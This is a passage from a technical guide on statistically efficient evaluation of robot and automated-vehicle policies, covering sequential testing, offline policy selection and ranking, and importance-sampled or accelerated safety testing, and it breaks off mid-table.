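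N-SCORE therefore adjusts ξ during the test. It sorts the earlier scores into bins, estimates how often each policy's score falls in each bin, and picks the ξ that would make X grow fastest if those estimates were right. A poor ξ lengthens the test but doesn't raise the error rate, as long as ξ depends only on earlier pairs.

The guarantee follows from a short calculation. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the policies' average scores, the expected multiplier for a pair is

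1 + ξ · (μ₁ − μ₀),

which is at most 1 whenever the new policy is no better. This is true whatever the common success rate, so N-SCORE doesn't have to check a list of rates as STEP does. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that X ever reaches 1/α to α.

The calculation also holds if the two scores in a pair are related, so the tester can start both policies from the same scene. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 60% of scenes, and the new one succeeds in all of those and another 10%. If each policy gets a different random scene, 28% of pairs are wins and 18% are losses, and X needs about 270 pairs with the best fixed ξ. With matched scenes, 10% of pairs are wins and none are losses. Eight wins then take about 80 pairs, even with ξ = 0.5. In practice, a new policy usually fails in some scenes where the old one succeeds, so matching usually saves fewer pairs than this.

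Both tests limit the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis. If the new policy is no better than the one in use, there is at most a 5% chance of concluding that it is. The probability that a policy is no better, given that it passed the test, is a different quantity, which also depends on how many of the policies tested are real improvements. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues confuse the two in the formula for their main theorem, but their proof establishes the correct version.

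### Savings on the Toyota data

The same paper replays data from the Toyota study by Barreiros and colleagues, which compared two policies on each of five long tasks. One policy was trained only on that task, and the other was pretrained on many tasks and then adapted to it. Each policy had 50 real trials per task, so the comparison used 500 trials in all. The table gives the number of trials per policy that each test needed to reach a decision at the 5% level.

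| Task | STEP, success only | N-SCORE, success only | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a bike rotor | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Cut an apple | undecided | undecided | 29 |
| Clean up litter | undecided | undecided | 36 |
| Clear a counter | 23 | 25 | 16 |
| Set up breakfast | 15 | 19 | 12 |
| Total trials, both policies | 376 | 388 | 286 |

With each trial scored only as a success or failure, STEP would have saved 25% of the 500 trials, N-SCORE 22%, and the least efficient of the paper's four tests about 15%. Stopping early saves many trials when one policy is clearly better, but a comparison between two close policies stays undecided and uses all 50. All of the savings here therefore came from the last two tasks.

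Partial credit raised the saving to about 45%. It also allowed a decision on the apple and litter tasks, where STEP had reached none. In 2,000 simulated trials of five other tasks, STEP saved 36% and N-SCORE with partial credit saved 70%. These figures come from one recorded sequence of results per task, so the savings could be quite different in another set of trials.

When the real robots' trials were scored with partial credit, the betting intervals of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, applied to the difference between the two policies' scores, needed 260 trials, while N-SCORE needed 286. N-SCORE needed fewer trials than the intervals on some other data. In one simulated comparison of two reinforcement learning algorithms on balancing a pendulum, it needed 267 trials per policy and the intervals needed 677.

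Partial credit helps most when neither policy finishes the task often. Suppose a task has eight equally weighted milestones, and the old policy always completes four and the new one six. Neither policy ever finishes the task, so if only full success counts, every pair is a tie and X stays at 1. With partial credit, the new policy scores 0.25 more in every pair. If ξ is close to 1, X passes 20 after 14 pairs.

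But a policy can earn more partial credit while succeeding less often. Suppose the old policy completes all eight milestones in half its trials and never moves in the other half, while the new one always completes six and then gets stuck. The average score rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and an evaluator using N-SCORE could conclude after about 22 pairs that the new policy is better, even though the success rate has fallen from 50% to zero. That conclusion is correct for the average score, but a factory that needs finished parts would be worse off with the new policy.

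A developer deciding what to train next can reasonably use partial credit, since it measures progress on a task that no policy completes reliably yet. When the decision is whether to replace a working controller, the main score should be the success rate, unless a partly finished task has real value. A tester who would accept the new policy if it scores better on either measure has to split the error limit between the two.

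### A fixed maximum or an open end

STEP can use all of its allowed error rate by the last planned trial, whereas N-SCORE usually leaves some unused because it has to remain valid however long the test continues. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues measured how many more trials N-SCORE needs as a result, using simulated success-or-failure comparisons with up to 1,000 trials per policy. STEP took 95 trials on average and N-SCORE took 118, or 24% more. Both detected about 96% of differences of 10 percentage points.

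In return, N-SCORE has no fixed maximum. If a comparison is undecided after 100 trials and the lab finds money for 50 more, the tester can continue from the current value of X. With STEP, the tester can continue only up to the maximum set in advance. If that maximum was 100, STEP has allotted the full 5% by then, and a new STEP plan for more trials would need its own error allowance.

Setting a high maximum at the start avoids this problem. The method's project page, *Sequential Testing for Efficient Policy (STEP) Comparison*, recommends a generous limit on the grounds that easy comparisons then need few additional trials. In the recorded results, raising the maximum from 50 to 500 added only four or five trials per policy, but in the simulated repeats it lengthened the average test by about half. The maximum should therefore be the largest number of trials the lab would be willing to run.

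STEP is the better choice when each trial is scored as success or failure and the budget has a firm limit, as in most tests of a replacement controller. N-SCORE suits partial credit, continuous scores such as energy saved (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and projects whose budget may change. Stopping early tends to exaggerate the gap between the policies with either test, so a factory that needs to know the size of the gap should run more trials after the decision.

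### When the test ends undecided

An undecided result doesn't show that two policies are equally good. In the carrot trials, Octo succeeded 68% of the time and OpenVLA 76%. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from OpenVLA being 4 points worse to 20 points better, so a factory that would gain a lot from a 15-point improvement can't rule one out.

The factory can still keep its old controller, since that decision doesn't require proof that the new one is no better. It can also continue the test if the plan allows. To have a good chance of reaching a decision with a gap like this one, it would need about 400 trials per policy, or 800 in all. At the manual rate of about 15 trials an hour given earlier, that is more than 50 hours of robot time, which might be better used to improve the new policy.

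Sometimes the new policy has another advantage, such as lower energy use, and the factory only needs to know that it isn't much worse. That calls for a different null hypothesis, that the new policy is worse by at least a margin m. The tester can adapt N-SCORE by adding the margin to each difference:

X ← X · (1 + ξ · (new score − old score + m)).

If the new policy is worse by m or more, the expected multiplier is again at most 1, so the same threshold applies. Suppose both policies have a true success rate of 80%. Showing that the new one is less than 10 percentage points worse would take about 200 pairs of trials with a well-chosen ξ. A margin of 5 points would require roughly four times as many. The factory has to choose the margin before the test, because if the factory could widen it afterwards, almost any undecided result would pass.

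## Choosing among many candidate policies on a small budget

Offline training usually produces many candidates because its results depend heavily on the algorithm and its settings. Combining four algorithms, two batch sizes and two learning rates gives 16 candidates, the number Bozkurt and colleagues trained for each of their tasks. Saving a copy of the policy at five points in each training run would give 80.

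If every candidate policy gets the same number of trials, most of the trials go to policies that nobody will use. With 160 trials, 16 candidates get ten each. The tester could instead run each candidate four times and drop the worse half, then run the remaining eight four more times and drop the worse half again. The last four get eight more trials each, and the better two of those get 16 more each. This also takes 160 trials, but gives each finalist 32. However, a good policy may be dropped because of bad luck in its first four trials.

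### Finding a good policy and proving it good

The usual measure of such a search is simple regret:

regret = (true average return of the best candidate) − (true average return of the chosen one).

Regret can be low even when the tester can't tell which candidate is best. If the top two succeed 80% and 78% of the time, choosing the wrong one lowers the success rate by two percentage points. By the earlier formula for comparing two policies, proving which is better would take about 6,500 trials of each. A tester who only needs a good policy can leave near-ties like this unresolved, and so needs far fewer trials than one who must rank the candidates.

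A policy chosen with low regret may still perform too poorly to use. If the best of 16 candidates succeeds 40% of the time, choosing it gives zero regret.

### Active offline policy selection

*Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the problem of choosing among offline-trained policies using both logs and a limited number of real trials. Its method starts from off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates, assumes that policies that take similar actions have similar returns, and uses an acquisition rule to decide which policy to run next.

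The assumption about similar policies takes the form of a Gaussian process, a model that treats the candidates' unknown average returns as jointly normal. The covariance between policies i and j is

K(i, j) = σ² · exp(−d(i, j) / ℓ).

Here d(i, j) is the average distance between the actions the two policies choose in the same logged states. Computing it needs no trials, and the paper used 1,000 randomly chosen states. σ² describes how much returns vary among candidates, and ℓ sets how quickly the similarity falls as d(i, j) grows. The model treats each OPE estimate and each trial's return as the policy's true return plus normal noise, with variance σ_ρ² for OPE estimates and σ_r² for trial returns.

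At any point the model gives each candidate k an estimated return m_k with a standard deviation s_k, and each pair of candidates a remaining covariance C. If policy k then earns a return r in a trial, the estimate for every candidate j changes by

[C(j, k) / (C(k, k) + σ_r²)] · (r − m_k).

The next trial goes to the policy with the highest upper confidence bound,

m_k + b · s_k.

A policy can therefore be chosen for a trial because its estimated performance is high or because that estimate is uncertain. Konyushkova and colleagues set b to 5 and found that values between 1 and 7 worked equally well.

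Suppose three policies, A, B and C, pour ice, and each trial is scored from 0 to 100. A and B behave alike, with a correlation of 0.8 between their returns, while C has a correlation of 0.2 with either. The model's prior mean return is 50 for each policy. The standard deviations of the true returns, the OPE errors and the trial noise are all 20, and b is 2. The rule picks A for the first trial, and A scores 30.

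| Policy | OPE estimate | Estimate before the trial | Upper bound | Estimate after the trial | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 67.1 | 92.5 | 56.5 | 77.9 |
| B | 70 | 65.5 | 90.8 | 59.2 | 83.3 |
| C | 60 | 56.7 | 84.8 | 55.8 | 83.8 |

A's score was 37.1 points below its estimate. B's covariance with A is 94 and the denominator is 561, so B's estimate falls by 0.168 × 37.1, or 6.2 points, although B has not run. C's estimate falls by only 1 point, and C narrowly gets the next trial. If the tester had to choose a policy now, the choice under the model would be B, based on its OPE estimate and one trial of a different policy. That evidence is reasonable to use in a search, but it would not justify approving B.

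### What each part contributes

Konyushkova and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated control tasks with 50 candidate policies each, and on four simulated robot-arm tasks and three Atari games with 200 each. They also tested it with every combination of the OPE estimates, the similarity model and the acquisition rule removed.

Starting from OPE estimates helped considerably throughout. After 100 trials on the robot-arm tasks, the full method had less than half the regret of OPE alone, while the same method without OPE estimates still had more regret than OPE alone. The similarity model helped in 11 of 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. The similarity model matters most when there are many candidates. With 25 candidates, equal testing came close to the full method after 100 trials, but with 200 it did much worse, while the full method was hardly affected. The extra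 candidates mostly resembled policies already in the set, so a trial of one gave information about several.

Choosing trials actively also worked better than choosing them at random, and the particular acquisition rule mattered little. Active selection also spared the equipment by testing bad policies less often. On the robot-arm tasks, the full method ran 0.17% of its trials on the worst tenth of the candidates, compared with 10.6% for a version that chose policies at random. However, the method has no explicit safety limit, and Konyushkova and colleagues assume that a safety controller on the hardware will end a dangerous trial.

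The method depends heavily on the quality of the OPE estimates. In a test with 50 trials on the nine control tasks, it always improved on the estimates it started from. But some OPE methods, including importance sampling, had such large errors that starting without their estimates would have given better results. Some of these estimates tended to rank good policies below bad ones. The model can learn from the trials that OPE is noisy, but it assumes that the estimates' errors are independent. Estimates for similar policies scored on the same logs are likely to share errors, and the model would then give their agreement too much weight. If the first few policies tested come out in a very different order from their OPE estimates, the tester should consider dropping the estimates.

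### The test with 36 robot policies

The real-world test used 36 policies for a robot arm that stacks objects of various shapes. The policies had been trained in simulation or from logs, without practice on the physical robot. In each experiment, the method chose among 20 of them. Fitted Q-evaluation was unusually accurate here, with a correlation of 0.84 between estimated and real returns, so OPE alone gave low regret. The full method reached even lower regret after fewer than 200 policy evaluations, though its results varied a good deal between experiments.

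Each of those evaluations was one stacking attempt with each of five groups of objects, so 200 evaluations would be 1,000 attempts. A tester with an OPE method this accurate might reasonably skip the search, take the candidate with the highest estimate and spend the trials on testing it. Konyushkova and colleagues don't say when a search should stop. They note that the OPE estimates were enough for some of their simulated tasks, without any trials, while other tasks needed more trials than the budget allowed.

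### Results as a function of the budget

The number of policies a developer can afford to try also affects which training algorithm to use. An algorithm that produces one excellent policy in 30 is useful only to someone who can find it. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, therefore propose reporting expected online performance, the expected return of the best policy among B drawn at random. If an algorithm's N policies have returns V₁ ≤ … ≤ V_N, this is

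Σ Vᵢ · [(i/N)ᴮ − ((i − 1)/N)ᴮ], summed from i = 1 to N.

The term in brackets is the probability that policy i is the best of the B policies drawn. For three policies with returns of 40, 60 and 90, the expected best return is 63 for one draw, 74 for two and 80 for three. A developer who has already measured all N policies can calculate the whole curve of expected best return against B without further trials.

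The curves for different methods can cross. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared behaviour cloning with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline reinforcement learning method that lowers the learned values of unseen actions.

| Policies tried | Behaviour cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 |
| 8 | – | 2,391 |
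| 30 | – | 2,832 |

Comparing only the best results would put CQL far ahead of cloning, but a developer who could try only three policies would do slightly better with cloning. The comparison is a little uneven because the data covers 30 settings for CQL and only three for cloning. Cloning also did well at small budgets on several other tasks, including simulated finance and energy management.

They also compared ways of picking which policies to try. Picking at random was competitive with OPE when the budget was small, and in some cases it was the best method. Konyushkova and colleagues found a large benefit from OPE, but their tasks were different, and OPE is useful only where its estimates are accurate. A tester with no evidence that OPE works on similar tasks loses little by trying some randomly chosen policies early.

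Expected online performance defines the budget as the number of policies tried, and it assumes that trying a policy reveals its true return. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov averaged 100 runs of each policy in their experiments, so a budget of three policies could mean 300 trials on a real robot. The measure also doesn't account for any damage done by policies that are tested but not selected.

### One noisy trial at a time

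Jackson and colleagues designed an evaluation protocol that counts individual trials. For each algorithm, they train 20 policies with settings drawn from the same range for every task, run each policy many times and store the returns. To simulate a developer's search, they draw eight of the 20 policies and use an upper-confidence rule to choose which one to test in each trial, taking one of its stored returns as the result. After each trial, they record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. They repeat the simulation 500 times to produce a curve of performance against the number of trials.

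No algorithm was best on all nine datasets. Some curves also dipped, meaning that more trials temporarily led to a worse choice. Jackson and colleagues traced this to "distractor policies", which have a lower average return than the best policies but a higher peak.

Suppose a steady policy always scores 80, while a distractor scores 100 half the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 70. After one trial each, the distractor looks better half the time. With five such distractors, there is a 97% chance that at least one looks better than the steady policy. Running ten trials of each policy lowers that chance to 61%. When a search starts by running every candidate once, each extra distractor makes it more likely that a worse policy will look best, and the dip was indeed deeper when the simulation included more policies. A developer with few trials should therefore cut the list of candidates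 first, using OPE if it is reliable.

### Ranking the candidates with AnyRank

Sometimes a developer needs a reliable ranking of the policies, for example to decide which of several training methods to pursue. Ranking M policies requires deciding which policy is better in each of M(M − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 pairs for 20 policies. The Bonferroni correction divides the total error rate equally among the pairs, so a total of 10% allows about 0.05% for each pair.

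AnyRank, the method of Badithela and colleagues, runs an N-SCORE test on each pair of policies. When it settles a pair, it passes that pair's error allowance to the pairs still undecided. With three policies and a total error rate of 5% split equally among the pairs, the thresholds change as follows.

| Pairs still undecided | Error rate for each | N-SCORE must reach | Straight wins needed (ξ = 0.5) |
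|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7% | 60 | 11 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 8 |

Passing on the allowance is safe because the guarantee limits the probability of making at least one error. A correct first decision uses none of the allowance. If the first decision was wrong, the ranking already contains an error, so a second one doesn't add to that probability.

A tester with advance estimates of the policies' performance can give pairs unequal shares. If dᵢ is the predicted gap for pair i, its starting share is

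α · exp(γdᵢ) / Σ exp(γdⱼ), summed over all pairs j,

where γ sets how much weight the predictions get. Pairs with a large predicted gap start with more, should finish early and then release their share to the harder pairs. Wrong predictions can slow the ranking but don't invalidate it. During the test, AnyRank favours policies whose undecided pairs have the largest shares. It also fills in what follows logically, so if A beats B and B beats C, the pair A and C needs no more trials.

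With AnyRank, the tester can stop at any time and report a partial ranking. Badithela and colleagues applied it to four policies from RoboArena, a crowd-sourced robot benchmark, with a total error rate of 10%. After 1,200 trials, AnyRank had not determined which of the top two policies was better. On the same data, the benchmark's own leaderboard method, which always produces a complete order, ranked one of them first. After more trials, AnyRank ranked the other one higher.

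On these four policies, AnyRank needed about 50% fewer trials than Bonferroni to complete the ranking. The reduction was smaller in simulations, at 37% for ten policies and 8% for five when each policy could have up to 5,000 trials. For 20 policies, neither method could rank every pair because some pairs were too close in performance.

On a towel-folding task, using a video model's predictions reduced the number of trials AnyRank needed by only 4%, from 204 to 195, even though the predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with real performance. On a second task, the correlation was only 0.18, and AnyRank took slightly more trials with the predictions than without them.

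A developer who only wants the best policy does not need a full ranking. Showing that one of 20 candidates beats all the others takes 19 pairwise comparisons, and the remaining 171 only determine the order of the other 19 policies. Even those 19 comparisons are unnecessary if the aim is low regret and a policy nearly as good as the best is acceptable.

### Testing or fine-tuning

A developer can also use robot time to train a policy further. Bozkurt and colleagues studied how to divide one budget between testing candidates and improving them. In their simulations, each round trained one of the 16 candidates for 4,000 steps and then tested it for 1,000, so the budget of a million steps allowed 200 rounds. At ten steps per second, a million steps would take about 28 hours of continuous running on a real robot.

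Their method fits a straight line to each candidate's recent scores and forecasts its score a few rounds ahead, with a margin of uncertainty s. It next trains the candidate with the smallest value of

(best score so far − forecast score) / s,

which is the one that needs the least luck to set a new record. A candidate that has stopped improving gives way to one that is still rising or is hard to predict.

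In the results, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best return any candidate could have reached with the full budget.

| Use of the budget | Average score |
|---|---|
| Choose the best candidate, no fine-tuning | 28.6 |
| Fine-tune all 16 equally | 63.1 |
| Fine-tune one chosen at random | 64.3 |
| Choose actively while fine-tuning | 82.3 |

Testing alone did badly because most of the candidates were poor. In the maze tasks, the average candidate was worse than a policy acting at random, and testing can't find a good policy in a set that doesn't contain one. The active method was weakest on a swimming robot and a four-legged robot, where it averaged 65 and 54. The candidates for these robots showed little improvement for many rounds, so the forecasts didn't favor any of them, and the method could use up the budget trying them all.

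Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, found stronger evidence for testing. Their simulated agents had a total of a million steps to collect their own data and then trained on it offline. Reserving 5% or 10% of the steps to test saved versions and keep the best one gave a higher average result in all 12 environments. Fine-tuning after the offline stage often made the policies worse. In one environment, performance fell sharply at first and passed its starting level only near the end of a million steps of fine-tuning, more than twice the original allowance.

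Many of the policies that Su and colleagues fine-tuned were already good, so fine-tuning could lower their performance more. Bozkurt and colleagues started with weak policies and kept the best version seen at any point, so a decline wasted steps but didn't affect the final choice. If OPE and a few trials of each candidate suggest that the best is far below the pass mark, fine-tuning is the better use of the robot. If a candidate appears to be above the pass mark, the trials should go to testing it. A fine-tuned policy, like any retrained policy, needs a new test.

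### Why the winner needs fresh trials

The highest score among candidates in real trials overstates that policy's performance, just as the highest estimate from the logs does. If 20 candidates all have a true success rate of 70% and each gets 20 trials, the highest observed rate will average 88%.

Using that score for approval would make false approvals much more common. Suppose the pass mark is 70% and approval requires at least 18 successes in 20 trials. A single policy with a true success rate of 70% would pass 3.5% of the time. If all 20 candidates have that success rate, the best scorer would pass 51% of the time. Running the winner for another 20 trials and counting only those brings the chance of false approval back to 3.5%.

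The winner's observed success rate is still an overestimate when some candidates really are better. Suppose true success rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each of the 20 candidates gets 50 trials. The winner's observed rate will average about 85% and its true rate about 76%. The winner is better than the average candidate, but only a bit more than a third of its apparent advantage is real.

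Konyushkova and colleagues' estimates partly correct for this, since their model pulls extreme scores towards those of similar policies, but the correction depends on the model's accuracy. The team also used the model to pick five promising versions of their best stacking policy from 69 saved during training. On the robot, all five scored higher than the version in use, by about 2% to 5%. The 5% is the highest of five noisy results, so new trials of that version would probably show a smaller gain. Bozkurt and colleagues' method is more prone to overestimation, because it keeps the version with the highest single evaluation out of about 200.

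The tester should therefore set aside the trials for a final test before the search begins. With 200 trials and a pass mark of 90%, the 76-trial test described earlier, which allows three failures, leaves 124 for the search. If the winner fails and the tester wants to try the runner-up, the 5% error rate has to be split between the two tests.

The tester can count the search trials if they correct for the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and a total error rate of 5%, an e-process for any one of them must reach 400 instead of 20. For the 90% pass mark and the bet used earlier, that takes 71 straight successes, including those from the search, compared with 36 in fresh trials. Reusing the search data therefore requires fewer new trials only if the winner has already succeeded more than 35 times in a row, and few small searches will produce a streak that long.

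## Choosing which conditions to test

A tester who has settled on one policy can still choose the conditions of each trial. If the tester draws them at random in the proportions expected in use, most of the trials may cover situations that the policy nearly always handles. Testing some conditions more often than they occur in use can make the estimate more precise, as long as the tester corrects for the different proportions afterwards.

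### Dividing trials among known conditions

In stratified sampling, the tester divides the conditions into groups, called strata, and fixes the number of trials in each. The estimated success rate is the average of the groups' observed rates, weighted by each group's share of use. Its variance is

Σ (share)² × (standard deviation)² / (trials in that stratum).

Suppose a robot works in bright light 90% of the time and in dim light 10% of the time. It succeeds in 98% of trials in bright light and 50% of trials in dim light, so its overall success rate is 93.2%. The standard deviation of a single trial's result is 0.14 in bright light and 0.50 in dim light.

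Neyman allocation minimizes the variance for a fixed total number of trials by assigning trials to each stratum in proportion to its share times its standard deviation. Here the products are 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126 and 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.050, so 100 trials divide into 72 bright and 28 dim.

| Plan for 100 trials | Bright / dim | Standard error | Random trials needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
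| Random conditions | about 90 / 10 | 2.5 points | 100 |
| In proportion to use | 90 / 10 | 2.1 points | 149 |
| Equal numbers | 50 / 50 | 1.9 points | 172 |
| Share × standard deviation | 72 / 28 | 1.8 points | 205 |

Fixing the number of dim trials at 10 out of 100 removes a third of the variance, because a test with randomly chosen conditions might include 5 dim trials or 15. Increasing the number of dim trials to 28 reduces the variance further, but the tester must then use the weighted average, because the raw success rate would average only 85%.

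A hard condition does not always need extra trials. If the robot always failed in dim light, the standard deviation would be zero and a few trials would be enough. The best allocation also accounts for cost by dividing each product by the square root of the cost per trial. If a dim trial cost four times as much, only 17 of every 100 trials should be dim.

Each condition's assumed share of use has to be right. If dim light makes up 20% of use instead of the assumed 10%, the true success rate is 88.4%, and running more trials won't correct the estimate. But the tester can recalculate it with the new shares, using the results already collected.

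### When the standard deviations are unknown

The tester usually has to learn the standard deviations during the test. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, start from the reduction in variance that one more trial would bring. For a stratum with n trials so far, it is proportional to

(share × standard deviation)² / [n(n + 1)].

If the standard deviations are known, always giving the next trial to the stratum with the largest value produces the best allocation for every total. Using estimates instead can produce a very poor allocation. Suppose the tester starts with five trials in each kind of light. There is a 90% chance that all five bright trials succeed. If they do, the estimated standard deviation in bright light is zero, and the rule assigns all 90 remaining trials to dim light.

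The estimated success rate will average about 95.0%, although the true rate is 93.2%. Its calculated standard error will be only about 0.5 percentage points, because the bright trials appear to have no uncertainty. In these cases, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate only about 5% of the time.

TS-Neyman reduces this risk by drawing a plausible variance for each stratum from a probability distribution. The distribution is wide for a stratum with few trials, so the method sometimes draws a high variance for it and gives it another trial. In a replay of data on online comments, the method's mean squared error was 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation, while rules that used the estimated variances directly could be more than ten times worse after small pilots. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the allocation approaches the ideal one and that ordinary confidence intervals become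 accurate as the number of trials grows, but not that those intervals are accurate after 50 trials.

The advantage over equal allocation is modest and shrinks when the strata have similar variances. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) shows that a two-stage version, which estimates the variances in a pilot, beats equal allocation if the variances differ and there are enough samples. A tester with a small budget can use a pilot to choose the allocation, then estimate the success rate from new trials alone. This discards the pilot data but keeps the ordinary stratified interval valid.

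### Oversampling rare failures

Importance sampling, the method used earlier to reweight logged trials, extends the idea to conditions that vary continuously or change during a trial. The tester draws conditions x from a distribution q(x) that favours dangerous ones and reweights each failure by how often its conditions occur in use, p(x):

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × (1 if trial i failed, otherwise 0).

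As with logged trials, p and q must be correct, and q must cover every condition in which the policy can fail.

Suppose 1% of the parts a robot arm handles are wet, and it drops 10% of wet parts but only one dry part in 10,000. Its overall failure rate is 0.11%, or about one drop in 910 random trials. If the tester uses wet parts in half of 1,000 trials, the arm will drop about 50 of them. To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester then weights each wet drop by 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 and each dry drop by 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. Random testing would need about five times as many trials for the same precision.

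However, one dry drop counts as much as 99 wet ones. About 95% of such tests contain no dry drop and give an estimate near 0.10%. The other 5% give about 0.30%. When no dry drop occurs, the calculated standard error is about 0.014 points, a third of the correct value, because the data does not contain the event that causes most of the variance. The tester should therefore check how much of the estimate comes from the largest weight in the data, and how large a weight a failure could have had.

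Oversampling more heavily makes this worse. If 99% of the trials were wet, a single dry drop would add 9.9 percentage points to the estimate. One protection is to draw at least half the trials from the natural mix, which keeps every weight at or below 2.

Subset simulation avoids large weights by splitting a rare failure into more common steps. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes multiplying the probabilities of these steps to estimate the failure rate. If a car comes within two metres of another in 10% of runs, within half a metre in 10% of those, and hits it in 10% of those, the collision rate is 0.1%. The tester has to restart runs from the near misses, which is easy in a simulator but difficult with a real machine.

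### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

Ordinary importance sampling breaks down in road traffic because so many drivers make so many decisions that the weights become extreme, as they do when reweighting long logged trials. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, solved this by changing the behaviour of only a few vehicles at critical moments. If a driver would cut in dangerously with a probability of 0.0001 and the test raises this to 0.5, a resulting crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, because every unaltered decision contributes a factor of 1.

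In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose when to change the surrounding traffic's behavior so that crashes happened more often. On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of these accelerated runs, about 20,000 times its rate in normal simulated traffic. After the accelerated runs were reweighted to correct for the changes, their estimate of the normal crash rate agreed with the one from normal simulation. Measuring that rate to within 30% took about 91,000 accelerated runs instead of 190 million normal ones.

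They then tested a real Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks. Software added virtual vehicles around the car. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 at Mcity, an urban track in Michigan, compared with an estimated 20 million or more in normal traffic.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. A newer version of Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, with an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The car also got stuck in a roundabout during the tests, and the developers fixed the fault that caused it.

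Measuring a car's crash rate to within 30% at 95% confidence takes about 43 crashes. A car that crashes every 330 miles would have that many in roughly 14,000 ordinary simulated miles, so it does not need accelerated testing. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 14 million miles. The 2023 simulations are therefore stronger evidence that the method works for rare crashes.

The two studies also show how much the estimate can depend on the test environment and the software version. The 2023 figures imply about one crash per 700,000 normal tests at Mcity. The studies used different versions of Autoware and different models of human traffic, so the gap between their estimates can't be attributed to either alone. Reweighting corrects for deliberate changes to the traffic, but not for errors in the traffic model. Simulated human drivers in the 2026 study crashed at almost exactly the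 real rate, but they had been calibrated to crash statistics, so this is weak evidence that they behave realistically around an automated car.

The real-world checks in 2026 were small. A Lincoln running Autoware drove several laps among virtual vehicles and had similar kinds of crashes. Liu and colleagues gave the software the true positions of other vehicles, so the test did not cover detection. They also ran ten cases with a Tesla and physical dummies, five with a left-turning car and five with a child crossing the road. The Tesla passed all ten, which shows that the procedure works on a track but is weak evidence about the car's crash rate. Neither study compared an accelerated estimate with the same car's crashes on public roads.

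Reweighting can also help with data from real roads. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses it to compare software versions that drove in different conditions. The method first learns a compact description of each driving situation, so the correction depends on whether that description includes the differences that affect the comparison.

### Choosing actions as well as starting conditions

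If the policy under test chooses its actions at random, the tester can also change how often each action occurs, as in the safety-constrained methods described earlier. Without a safety constraint, Mukherjee and colleagues give the most efficient probability for action a in state s, for problems with few states that never repeat within a trial. It is proportional to

π(a|s) × √[σ²(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) · M²(s′)],

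where π is the policy under test, σ² the variance of the immediate reward, P the probability of reaching state s′ and M(s′) the variability still to come from there. This is the share-times-standard-deviation rule again, with later uncertainty included. Suppose a policy chooses equally between two aisles. One gives a reward with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the other gives a fixed reward but leads to a grasp with a standard deviation of 0.5. The tester should choose the second aisle five times as often.

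Chen and colleagues trace the development of such methods. In 2017, Hanna and others used gradient descent to search for a good behaviour policy, but the step size that worked varied between environments by a factor of up to 100,000, and tuning it required real runs. In 2022, Zhong and others introduced a method that directed collection towards under-sampled data, but it needed complete logs from known policies similar to the one under test. Liu and Zhang's 2024 method learns the behaviour policy from logs, and the trials in those logs can be incomplete.

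These methods cannot improve the evaluation of a deterministic policy, because data from actions it would never take does not help. Many robot policies are deterministic or have action probabilities that are hard to calculate. For these policies, choosing the starting conditions is usually more practical.

### Predicting untested combinations

A policy that performs many tasks may have too many conditions to test them all. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses results from some policy-task pairs to predict others. A small neural network predicts each pair's success rate or the distribution of a continuous score. Its inputs are a label for the policy and a numerical representation of the task's description that gives extra weight to the verb.

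To measure its uncertainty, they run the network ten times with different parts switched off. The information gain is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the ten predictions. If five predictions are 10% and five are 90%, the gain is 0.53 bits. If all ten are 50%, it is zero, because the network's versions agree that the result is a coin toss. The next test is the pair with the highest

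(information gain) / (λ × cost of switching tasks + 1),

where λ sets how much the switching cost matters. Testing starts with three trials of every policy on one random task. Each later choice also gets three trials, and one choice in ten is random.

Anwar and colleagues replayed four sets of results. Two came from real-robot tests, one of 5 policies on 81 tasks and the other of 4 policies on 29. The other two came from a simulator with 50 tasks, and covered 10 policies and 11 saved versions of one policy. Over 1,500 trials, choosing trials by information gain often estimated average performance with less effort than choosing at random, but was only slightly better at predicting the full distribution of results. The 81-task set had just one real trial for each pairing of policy and task, so the replay had to assume how much repeated trials would vary.

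A Gaussian process can make similar predictions across continuous conditions such as brightness. The method is the same as in the search among candidate policies, except that the covariances now describe how similar two conditions are. Suppose the prior success rate is 70% at every brightness, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The policy then succeeds in nine of ten trials at one brightness, a rate of 90% with a standard error of about 15 points.

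| Correlation with the tested brightness | New estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same brightness) | 82.8% | 12.0 points |
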